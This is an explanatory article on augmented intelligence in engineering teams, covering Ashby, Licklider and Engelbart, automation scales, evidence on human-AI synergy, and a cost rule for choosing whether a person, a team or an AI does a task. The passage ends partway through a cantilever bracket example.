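# Augmented intelligence: engineering teams in which people frame problems and AI drafts solutions

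## What augmented intelligence means and how it divides the work

Augmented intelligence is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to extend what a person can understand, design or decide, while leaving the final decision to that person. Automation transfers a whole task to a machine. The same software can serve either purpose, depending on who makes the final decision. *Augmented Intelligence*, an undated introduction from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), likewise uses the term for systems in which a human remains the final decision-maker, as opposed to systems meant to run without human intervention.

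For example, a factory might need a bracket to hold a 12-kilogram pump to a machine's frame. If the design process is automated, a buyer types the pump's weight and the positions of its bolts into a form. Software generates shapes, computes the stress in each, discards those that would bend too far, and sends the first that passes to a metal printer. Engineers wrote the software's rules earlier, but nobody looks at this bracket before it ships.

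In the augmented version, an engineer writes down the bracket's purpose, the space it can take up, the metal to use, the loads she assumes and the tests it must pass. An AI returns four shapes. She rejects one because a fitter couldn't get a spanner onto the rear bolt, a requirement she had not thought to write down. She rejects another because its stress calculation leaves out vibration. She asks for a thicker rib on one of the remaining two, checks the result, and releases the drawing under her own name.

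The augmented version has four steps: frame, draft, review and decide. A frame is the problem statement given to the AI, including the goal, constraints, assumptions and tests of success. A draft is a candidate solution that an AI has made and no person has yet accepted, such as a part geometry, a piece of code or a calculation. To review is to examine a draft before anyone accepts it, and the reviewer here is a person unless the text says otherwise. To decide is to accept the draft, reject it or send it back. Teams rarely go straight through the steps in order. In the spanner example, room for the tool was added to the frame only after a draft had left none, and people may not be able to finish framing a problem before they start solving it.

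IEEE describes engineering design similarly, with optimisation software proposing structural or thermal configurations and the designer weighing them against manufacturing constraints and regulations. It recommends that such tools present ranked alternatives with estimates of uncertainty, because a single authoritative answer is harder to question. Its evidence that this arrangement works comes from a study of cancer detection in lymph nodes, in which people and AI together had an error rate of 0.5 percent, against 3.5 percent for people alone and 7.5 percent for AI alone. Researchers call this synergy, meaning that a person and AI together do better than either does alone. However, one study of one kind of medical image is weak evidence for a whole approach to engineering. Cancer detection also has one right answer for each slide, whereas a pump bracket can have many acceptable designs and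 many bad ones that pass the written tests.

### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of augmented intelligence is older than any software that could draft an engineering part. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). He observed that few people had scored above 150 on intelligence tests and none above 200, while the problems of a modern economy kept getting harder. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) considered it as futile to look for a cleverer leader as it would have been for the Romans to breed stronger slaves. Engines had multiplied muscle by letting a small effort at the controls direct a large supply of power from elsewhere, and he wanted to multiply thought in the same way.

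Ashby's argument depends on the claim that intelligence is mostly selection. He said that producing answers is easy, since any random process will eventually produce all of them. His example was an equation of 13 symbols, each drawn from an alphabet of 50. There are 50¹³ such strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits can encode the equation. If the collisions of air molecules are read as binary digits, he calculated, every cubic centimetre of air emits the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The air also emits all the wrong equations, and a mathematician adds the ability to discard them.

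Selection can be measured, which makes amplification possible. A choice among *N* equally likely alternatives takes log₂ *N* bits. Ashby imagined hesitating between two plumbers, Brown and Green, and settling on Green, a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. Both choices pick out the same man, but the small one leads to a much larger one. Similarly, a person might specify an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and leave a machine to search for an organisation that meets all three conditions.

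The machine would do this by veto. Ashby coupled the system that needs a solution to a second system that can come to rest only when the stated conditions hold. Until then, the second system keeps disturbing the first with random changes. His device, the Homeostat, worked this way on a small scale. When its four needles were not stable at their central positions, it went through random settings from a stock of about 300,000 until they were.

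Ashby's user therefore does one of the four steps, framing the problem. The machine then drafts solutions, tests them and stops at the first that passes. By the definitions above, this is closer to automation with a human-written goal than to augmented intelligence, even though the modern field traces its ancestry to Ashby. It is also risky because the machine determines anything the three conditions leave out, so a society could meet them all and still be one that nobody would choose to live in.

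In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider foresaw a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. Computers do the "routinizable" work in between. They turn hypotheses into testable models, run the models against data, plot graphs and answer questions. People also handle the rare situations that no programmer anticipated. Licklider thought this job important because such situations, though individually unlikely, are together too probable to neglect.

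He based this division on observations of his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as working time, and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech, each of which used a different measure of noise. Converting the results to a comparable form took several hours, after which he saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also noticed that he had been choosing which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they would involve.

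Licklider studied only himself, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate. Keeping the record took so much of his time at first that he had to scale back the plan. His figure of 85 percent for preparatory work can still illustrate how much such a partnership could gain. If machines had done that preparation instantly, only the other 15 percent would have remained, and he could have done 1/0.15, or between six and seven times, as much work in the same hours. If they had only halved the preparation time, he could have done 1/(0.15 + 0.425), or about 1.7 times, as much. Both calculations assume that checking the machines' work takes no time.

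Licklider wanted computers to help with the thinking as well as the clerical work, and one of his two main aims was to bring them into the formulation of problems. The machines of his day could solve only problems that someone had already specified in full, and an unforeseen case halted the process. He thought many technical problems could be solved faster through guided trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in the reasoning along the way. His other aim was speed. He described a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week, when the battle would already be over, receives a 20-foot sheet of paper that only suggests a tactic worth simulating.

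Two of Licklider's caveats have aged well: he expected the partnership to be temporary, and he was unsure how long it would last. He was ready to concede that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. He claimed only "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do significant military thinking alone by 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though Licklider remarked that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

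The other caveat is that some systems look like partnerships but are not. Licklider wrote that the people who remained in some large control systems were there "more to help than to be helped". Designers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left the remaining tasks to human operators. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines". The warning applies directly to engineering with AI. A team can put a person at the review step because her judgement improves the bracket or because nobody has yet managed to automate the approval, and the two jobs look the same on an organisation chart.

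Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, supplied the word "augmenting" and the most concrete example. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined the phrase as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, gain the understanding they need and derive solutions. Engelbart illustrated it with an imaginary architect working at a three-foot-square screen with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect enters a six-inch floor slab and eight-foot concrete walls, and the clerk redraws the building on its hillside. When the architect worries that glare from the windows might blind drivers, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then has the clerk trace the daily movements of everyone who will use the building to find where they will get in each other's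 way.

In this story, the architect has "already dreamed up" the layouts, and the computer clerk never proposes a building. It displays information, does calculations, and stores the drawings along with the reasoning behind the design, so that a builder or another architect can later go through both and add notes.

Engelbart thought the computer needed improving along with the language people use to describe a problem, the methods they follow and the training that makes them good at using the rest. On this view, a company that buys an AI system and changes nothing else has made only one of these improvements. In the shorter version that Howerton and Weeks (1963) printed in *Vistas in Information Handling*, he distinguished the processes a person carries out alone from those an artefact carries out without human intervention, and he treated everyday work as a hierarchy of these processes.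 He proposed to augment computer programming first.

Set against the four steps, the three schemes come out as follows.

| Step | Ashby | Licklider | Engelbart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | A person states the conditions | A person sets goals and criteria, with the computer's help in formulating the problem | The architect |
| Draft | The machine, by random variation | A person proposes hypotheses; the computer turns them into working models | The architect, while the computer redraws |
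| Review | The machine, by veto | A person, with elementary evaluations from the computer | The architect, with the computer's calculations |
| Decide | The machine stops when the conditions hold | A person | The architect |

An engineering team that uses AI today doesn't quite match any of the columns. The machine drafts, as in Ashby's scheme, and a person reviews and decides, as in the other two. Licklider's scientist and Engelbart's architect judged their own ideas, but the engineer with four brackets on her screen has to judge shapes she did not think of, so she cannot rely on remembering the reasons for them.

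### What the label covers now

The phrase "augmented intelligence" became popular again in the 2010s. IBM favoured it for its commercial AI, and the American Medical Association adopted it in its policy on AI in medicine. It is easy to see why the term would appeal to a company with nervous customers or to a body that represents professionals. Readers can learn little from the label alone about how a given system divides the work.

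Researchers also disagree about whether the AI should be a colleague or a tool. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces both views to the 1960s, the first to Licklider and the second to Engelbart. Designers who see the AI as a tool give priority to control and clear responsibility, while those who see it as a partner may give it more autonomy. Tong describes Licklider's partners as "co-equal", which goes further than Licklider's own account. Licklider compared the interaction to thinking with a colleague, but he left the goals and the evaluation to people, "at least in the early years", and gave the computer a secondary role in diagnosis and pattern recognition.

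The related term "human-AI team" is looser still. It usually means people and AI systems that depend on one another to reach a common goal. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers on such teams by features such as who leads, how members communicate and how far each depends on the others, and found five distinct types. In one of the papers they cite, a person and an AI check faces at the door of a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI fly a reconnaissance mission. Findings about either team may not apply to an engineer who reviews AI drafts. Her work is mostly what Hughes and Habli call sequential, because one member must act before the other can, and it becomes reciprocal when she sends a draft back.

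### Lists and levels

The first of two classic ways to divide work between people and machines is to list what each does better. In 1951 a group under the American psychologist Paul Fitts reported to the US Air Navigation Development Board on the future of air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951), included such a list, which engineers now call Fitts's list. It rated people better at improvising, generalising from particular cases and exercising judgement, and machines better at working fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks and computing. Read literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator.

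The machine column keeps changing. Henneman and colleagues warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Licklider made a similar comparison nine years later and called it hazardous, because the capabilities of computers were growing almost daily. The computers he described were fast and accurate, but they could do only what they were programmed to do and worked only in languages unlike human ones. People could reprogram themselves as new information came in. An AI that turns a paragraph of ordinary English into working code no longer has several of those limits.

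An out-of-date list can be revised, but the literal rule has a worse problem. If a company follows it faithfully and revises the list every year, another job moves to the machines each time they improve, and the operator keeps whatever is left. Eventually the company arrives at Licklider's humanly extended machine without anyone having chosen it. To avoid this, it needs a reason for keeping a person in place other than the machine's present weaknesses. One such reason is that someone must answer for the bracket, which still applies when the software gets better at brackets. The 1951 group also considered other factors, including cost, training and whether operators would keep their skills, but the short list that made the report famous leaves them out.

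The second way replaces the two columns with a scale. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in 1978. At the bottom, the person does everything unaided. Further up, the computer offers a set of alternatives, then narrows them down, then recommends one. At higher levels, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, or unless the person objects within a set time. At the top, it decides and acts without regard to the person. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each have its own level. The augmented bracket might score high on analysis, since software computes every stress, and much lower on choice.

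A scale dates more slowly than a list because it describes how work is arranged rather than who is better at what. However, it does not help a team choose a level, and a single scale implies that more automation always means less human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman disputes this. As Tong reports, he puts automation and human control on separate axes and asks designers to aim for high levels of both. A digital camera, for example, handles light metering and stabilisation automatically while the photographer stays in charge of the picture. The photographer can judge the picture at a glance and take another if needed. Checking a thousand lines of generated code takes much longer, so it is less clear that an engineer can have both high automation and high control without hours of review.

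### In the loop and on the loop

For an engineering team, the most important distinction on the scale is whether a human is in the loop or on the loop. A human is in the loop when the work cannot proceed without a person's action. A human is on the loop when the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and may intervene. If an AI writes a change to a company's software and the change waits until an engineer approves it, she is in the loop. If the change goes live at once and she gets a notice with a button that reverses it, she is on the loop. The software and the engineer may be the same in both cases, but if she is away, the change waits in the first case and goes live without her review in the second.

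IEEE uses "human-in-the-loop" in a sense common in machine learning, where people's corrections become training data for the next version of a model. A system can collect such corrections for months without waiting for anyone's approval. In the sense used here, being in the loop requires a person to act, but not to think about the action. An engineer who approves every change within seconds is in the loop, even though she could tell her company little about its software.

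Being on the loop demands more of the person watching, who has to notice a fault, understand it and act in time. How long she has depends on the work. A team can often reverse a faulty change to a web page in minutes with little harm, but she has to catch a fault in the bracket before the printer starts.

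## Deciding whether a task suits a person, an AI or both

Saying that humans and AI work well together can mean that a person does better with an AI than without it, or that the pair also does better than the AI alone, which is called synergy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives an example in which only the first was true. Cabrera and colleagues asked people to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. People alone got 55 percent right and the AI alone got 73 percent. People who saw the AI's answer before giving their own got 69 percent, 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone.

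If a law or a customer requires an engineer to review the work, the AI can't do the job alone, so an engineering team only needs to know whether the engineer does better with AI than without it. If the team could leave the engineer out, someone also has to measure how well the AI does by itself.

### Results from many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they converted each one to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

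The human-AI combinations scored well above people alone, at *g* = 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74 percent of people without it. But the combinations scored below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, at *g* = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On average, the experimenters would have got better scores by using only the stronger of the two.

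They also split the results by type of task. In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of answers, as with the hotel reviews. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Combinations did worse than the better party at deciding (*g* = −0.27, interval −0.44 to −0.10). At creating, the estimate was a gain of 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48), which is consistent with a small loss as well as a respectable gain. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks. Combinations did better at creating than at deciding (*P* = 0.006), but the data don't establish that they outperform the better party at creating.

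Later summaries often leave out the interval. Tong reports positive synergy in content creation as a finding and extends it to problem formulation, which Vaccaro and colleagues did not estimate separately. Even their own business school, MIT Sloan, lists creating content among the tasks in which combinations are most likely to succeed.

The contrast is also less encouraging for engineers than it looks. Designing a bracket is a creation task, but in an augmented team the AI does much of the creating. The engineer mostly reviews drafts, choosing from a short list of options: accept, reject or send back. Her job therefore resembles the tasks in which combinations of people and AI did worst.

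Most of the AI in those experiments could only classify or predict, not draft designs. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, code or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found 420 papers with 1,955 results, hardly any of them in the earlier set. Much as before, human-AI combinations beat people alone, by *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

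The estimate of synergy comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others did not measure the AI alone. Those 54 may differ from the rest. The analysis also excludes work that has not passed peer review, so it tends to leave out experiments on the newest models.

AI agents did nearly all the work of the new analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. An auditing agent from another company's model family agreed with 90 percent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 percent of those on full papers. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. The average also matches the 2024 result, which people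 produced by hand, and that is probably the better reason to trust it.

### Why a pair can do worse than its better half

In the 2024 analysis, the best predictor of synergy was whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Cabrera and colleagues got both results with the same kind of participants, the same interface and an equally accurate AI. When the task was to tell birds apart in pictures, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing the AI's mistakes, while people who can't recognize a fake review can't tell when the AI has misjudged one. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, the person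 made the final decision, so the team's accuracy depended on how well that person could spot the AI's mistakes.

If they are right, synergy can disappear without anyone doing a worse job. Suppose an engineer is better than the AI at sizing brackets this year and improves its results substantially by correcting them. Next year's model is better than she is. She reviews as carefully as before, but more of her corrections now replace a good dimension with a poor one. The firm will see that she and the AI did better together than last year, and may never find out that the AI alone would have done better than both of them.

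A team may get better results by giving the person and the AI the parts of the task each does better, instead of having both answer the same question. In the bracket example, the software might compute every stress while the engineer decides whether a fitter can reach the bolts. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis fixed such a split in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps. In the larger 2026 set, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for new experiments, because they tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the labour may differ in other ways.

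The experiments may also have understated how well people can do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis to see what participants had a chance to learn. A typical study consisted of one session with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers had any condition in which people found out the right answers. The other participants had to decide how far to trust an AI without learning when it had been wrong.

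Feedback on the right answers seems to matter most when the AI explains itself. When people saw explanations but not the right answers, human-AI combinations fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). When people saw both, the combinations did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero and the estimate comes from only 24 results. A persuasive explanation may do harm when nobody can check it against what happened. None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so Berger and colleagues call their result correlational.

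Some engineers get feedback much sooner than others. A programmer who accepts a faulty draft may see a test fail within minutes. An engineer who accepts a bracket that will crack from vibration may not find out for three years, or may never find out if she has changed jobs. The programmer therefore has a much better chance of learning when to overrule the AI. A firm could give the bracket engineer some of the same experience by mixing drafts with known flaws into her work and telling her afterwards which flaws she missed.

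Practice alone may not make people more creative when they work with AI. The University of Cambridge describes three linked studies, each with 160 to 200 people, on ideas for social and environmental problems. Human-AI pairs did not become more creative over time. Creativity improved only when the person and the AI refined ideas together. People seldom did more of this on their own, but results improved when the researchers told them to put more effort into it.

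### Three experiments with professionals

Many of the pooled experiments used students or people recruited online for small payments. Three later trials tested people on work from their own occupations, but none also tested the AI working alone.

For *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues ran a one-day online workshop at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024 and analysed the work of 791 professionals. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist in research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit, such as developing a new product or package. Expert judges then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

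The scores below show how far each group's average lay above that of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding a second person to work with the AI barely changed the average score. However, 15 percent of pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with under 6 percent of people working alone without AI. Pairs without AI fell in between, and their differences from pairs with AI could easily be due to chance, both in reaching the top tenth (*p* = 0.190) and in average score (*p* = 0.242).

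The workshop also provides rare evidence of how well people choose among ideas. Everyone had to produce five ideas and develop one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while pairs using AI did so about 37 percent of the time. Choosing at random would give 20 percent. The people with AI still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better overall. But the lower rate is a concern for an engineering team, because the engineer's job is to choose. *The Cybernetic Teammate* offers several possible reasons, including that the AI tends to agree with its users and that people may know an idea less well if they didn't think of it.

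There are other reasons for caution. The AI groups received recommended prompts and an hour of training in using the tool for this kind of task. Their proposals were more than twice as long as those of people working alone without AI, and judges may have mistaken length for quality. Four of the paper's authors work for Procter & Gamble. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences, which raises the question of what GPT-4 would have scored by itself.

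Some of the same researchers had earlier run an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, giving some of them GPT-4 and others no AI. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues reported the results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (a working paper in 2023, published in *Organization Science* in 2026). According to the working paper, on a set of 18 tasks about inventing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with AI completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 percent better. The researchers also set a business case that required reconciling a spreadsheet with interview notes, and designed it so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84 percent of the time, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to.

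The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do. Two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant may lie on opposite sides of it. The boundary has moved a long way since GPT-4, so the particular tasks are a poor guide to what today's models can do. But these consultants couldn't see where the boundary lay, and a team that sorts its tasks by how hard they feel will make the same mistake.

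*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from their own projects, whose code they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI than when they couldn't.

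METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and reported in February 2026 that AI's effect on developers' speed had probably changed. It estimated that AI now cut working time by 18 percent among developers from the original study and by 4 percent among new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR put little trust in either estimate because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so the true saving may well be larger. The 19 percent slowdown in the original study therefore applies to tools from early 2025 and is not a current estimate. The developers' error about their own speed, nearly 40 percentage points, is harder to dismiss and is a good reason to time the work instead of relying on people's own estimates.

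*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), would be relevant here, but its results are unusable. It reported that an AI tool raised the number of new materials found in a company's laboratory by 44 percent, and that the best scientists gained most because they were better at judging the AI's suggestions. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Articles written before then still contain the figures.

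### A rule based on cost

An engineer can't use these averages to decide who should do a particular task, but she can compare what the task would cost under each arrangement, including the cost of undetected mistakes.

Let *h* be the hours the person would need to do the task by hand. With an AI, someone spends *f* hours framing the problem, the AI's draft costs the equivalent of *d* hours, and the person reviews it in *v* hours. She accepts a share *p* of the drafts and does the task by hand when she rejects one. A flaw in the finished work causes a loss of *L*, also counted in hours. The final flaw rates are *a* for the person alone, *b* for the team and *c* for the AI alone.

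As an invented example, suppose that *h* = 8, *f* = 1, *d* = 0.2, *v* = 2 and *p* = 70 percent, and that the flaw rates are 1 percent for the person, 3 percent for the team and 33 percent for the AI.

| Arrangement | Expected cost | With the illustrative values |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | *h* + *aL* | 8 + 0.01*L* |
| Team | *f* + *d* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h* + *bL* | 5.6 + 0.03*L* |
| AI alone | *f* + *d* + *cL* | 1.2 + 0.33*L* |

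The AI alone takes the least work but makes the most mistakes, so it takes the least time overall when mistakes hardly matter. Its total time equals the team's when 1.2 + 0.33*L* = 5.6 + 0.03*L*, which gives *L* = 4.4/0.3, or about 15 hours. The team's total time equals the person's when 5.6 + 0.03*L* = 8 + 0.01*L*, which gives *L* = 120 hours. The team takes the least time when *L* is between 15 and 120 hours, and above 120 hours the person should do the task by hand.

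The best choice for the bracket depends on where it will be used. If it will hold a dummy weight in a test rig, where a flaw would waste about five hours, the AI alone is best. Its expected total, including time lost to failures, is about 2.9 hours, against 5.8 for the team and 8.1 for the person. If the bracket will hold a spare pump and a failure would waste 50 hours, the team is best at 7.1, against 8.5 for the person and 17.7 for the AI. If a falling pump would stop the factory and waste 400 hours, the person is best at 12, against 17.6 for the team and 133 for the AI.

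In this example the team has a higher flaw rate than the person, so an experiment that measured only accuracy would show no synergy. The team is still the cheapest of the three over a wide range because it saves time. The rule is a crude version of a suggestion Vaccaro and colleagues made in 2024, that researchers should include the expected cost of different errors when they measure performance, since a rare error in a medical diagnosis may outweigh a better average.

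It also implies that the team spends fewer hours than the person only if *p* is greater than (*f* + *d* + *v*)/*h*, which is 40 percent here. The threshold is higher for an expert who works quickly by hand. If she could do the same task in four hours, and framing and review took as long as before, the AI's drafts would have to pass more than 80 percent of the time. This may partly explain why AI slowed METR's developers, who knew their code well and accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They were judging pieces of code, not whole tasks, so the figure is only a rough stand-in for *p*.

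### How much depends on the reviewer

The illustrative values assume an excellent reviewer. A third of the drafts are flawed, she accepts 70 percent of all drafts, and only 3 percent of the finished work has a flaw. To achieve this, she must catch about 11 of every 12 flawed drafts and reject almost no good ones.

Suppose instead that she catches a share *q* of the flawed drafts and still rejects no good ones. She then does *cq* of the tasks by hand, and the team's flaw rate *b* becomes *c*(1 − *q*) + *cqa*. The other values don't change.

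| Flawed drafts she catches | Team's flaw rate | Team is cheapest when *L* is |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 16.7 percent | 20 to 22 hours |
| 75 percent | 8.5 percent | 16 to 38 hours |
| 92 percent | 3 percent | 15 to about 120 hours |
| 98 percent | 1 percent | above 14 hours |

If the reviewer catches half the flawed drafts, the team is the right choice for almost no tasks. Below 20 hours the firm might as well ship the AI's draft, and above 22 the reviewer might as well do the work herself. If she catches 98 percent, the team is the best choice for all but trivial work, because its flaw rate is then slightly lower than hers alone. Between these two catch rates, the lower limit moves by only six hours while the upper limit rises from 22 hours to infinity, so better review mainly lets a team take on more serious work.

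However, better review usually takes longer. With the original values, suppose an extra hour of review cuts the team's flaw rate from 3 to 2 percent without changing *p*. The team's expected time is now 6.6 + 0.02*L* hours. Its upper limit rises from 120 to 140 hours, and its lower limit from 15 to 17. The extra hour saves an expected 0.01*L* hours, so it is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 100 hours. A sensible team would therefore review quickly below that point and slowly above it.

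Review can also be worse than no review. If the engineer approves every draft after a twelve-minute glance, the flaw rate stays at the AI's 33 percent and each draft takes an extra 0.2 hours. Although she is nominally in the loop, this is worse than using the AI alone at every value of *L*.

Suppose a better AI makes flaws in only 5 percent of its drafts and the engineer still catches 92 percent of them. The AI alone is then the best choice up to about 52 hours and the team is the best choice above that, so she should never start from scratch. But she may find it harder to stay alert when 19 drafts in 20 are fine. If she becomes careless and catches only half the flaws, the team is the best choice only between 89 and about 300 hours, and above that she should do the work herself.

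### What the rule leaves out

The rule considers only three arrangements, and the most obvious omission is having the engineer do the work and the AI check it. Suppose she spends half an hour going through the AI's comments, and this halves her flaw rate to 0.5 percent. The expected total is then 8.5 + 0.005*L* hours, which is less than that of working alone once *L* exceeds 100 hours. With the original values, working alone was the best choice only when *L* exceeded 120 hours, so this option would replace it completely. For serious work, the rule should probably recommend doing the task by hand and then having the AI check it.

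It also treats all flaws as equally bad. An AI's flaws might be no more common than an engineer's but stranger or more expensive. If the firm uses the same AI for 200 brackets, one misunderstanding about vibration could affect all 200, whereas 200 tired engineers would make different mistakes. If one bad failure could bankrupt a firm, the firm should not add up expected losses as if they would average out over many years.

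The rule also doesn't account for quality beyond the absence of flaws. The people at Procter & Gamble used AI to get better ideas, and a bracket that weighs half as much may be worth far more than the hours spent on it. The rule also covers only the present task, although the team learns something each time it does the work. An engineer who always starts from a draft may get worse at working by hand, which would raise *h* and *a* for later tasks. In some work, a licence or contract rules out using AI alone, even when the rule would favour it.

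The flaw rates are the hardest numbers to get, because flaws the reviewer missed don't appear in her records. A team can estimate the rates by doing a sample of tasks all three ways and having another engineer examine the results without knowing which is which. For *c*, that engineer examines the drafts before anybody corrects them. This is expensive, and a new model may make the results obsolete within months. A team that can't afford it can at least calculate the limits with an optimistic and a pessimistic guess for each rate. If the same arrangement is best with both, the team can choose it without knowing the exact rates.

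### Other models of the cost of checking

Engineers were comparing costs like these long before generative AI. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow considered a machine that recognises characters and may refuse to classify a doubtful one, which someone then has to deal with. He showed that the machine should refuse whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of an error.

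A team can combine the rule above, which sends every draft of a given kind to the reviewer, with Chow's rule, which is applied case by case. Let *e* be the probability that a particular draft has a flaw. Review catches the flaw with probability *q*, which avoids the loss *L* but requires *h* hours of work by hand. Ignoring the small chance that this work introduces a new flaw, review is worthwhile when *qe*(*L* − *h*) is greater than *v*. With a loss of 50 hours and a reviewer who catches 92 percent of flaws, *e* must be greater than 2/(0.92 × 42), or about 5 percent. The reviewer could skip drafts with a lower chance of a flaw and spend the time on the others. The saving depends on knowing *e*. If the team estimates it from the AI's confidence, drafts that are confidently wrong will skip review.

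*Human Versus Automation in Responding to Failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) presents a method closer to the rule above. It compares the expected value of having a person or a machine respond to a possible fault in a system, based on the probability of a fault, the error rates and the harm from each outcome. The model weighs missed faults and false alarms separately. In the rule above, a false alarm occurs when the reviewer rejects a good draft and then spends eight hours doing the task again. An overcautious reviewer can use up all the time the AI saved, even if no flaw reaches a customer.

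Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) have since applied the idea to whole economies in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They contrast the rapidly falling cost of automating work with the cost of verifying it, which depends on scarce human time. The same imbalance appears in the illustrative team, where instant drafts would save 0.2 hours per task, while halving the review time would save a full hour. Even if instant drafts never needed rework, framing and review would still take three hours, so the engineer could do at most 8/3, or about 2.7, times as many tasks as she does by hand.

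## Framing the problem for the AI

The cost comparison assumed that the engineer would write the frame in an hour and get it right. If she gets it wrong, the part can fail even if the AI does everything she asked.

Everything in a frame, from the goal to the tests, depends on what counts as the problem and whose needs matter. People often make these choices without noticing, because a problem usually comes already named. Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, give the example of an office where employees complain that the lifts are too slow, but running them faster would be unsafe. The designer is stuck if she treats the problem as the speed of the lifts, but if she treats it as the frustration of waiting, she can improve the waiting area. The new frame also changes whose needs count, since a more pleasant waiting area doesn't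 help a courier with thirty more deliveries to make.

### A bracket that meets its frame and fails

For an invented example simpler than the pump bracket, suppose an engineer needs an aluminium bracket that is fixed to a machine at one end and loaded at the other (a cantilever). The bracket is *L* = 100 mm long and *b* = 30 mm wide, and its free end carries *F* = 2 kN, roughly the weight of 200 kilograms. She asks an AI for the lightest solid rectangular bar in which the stress stays within σ = 138 megapascals (MPa), half the stress at which a common aluminium alloy starts to bend permanently.

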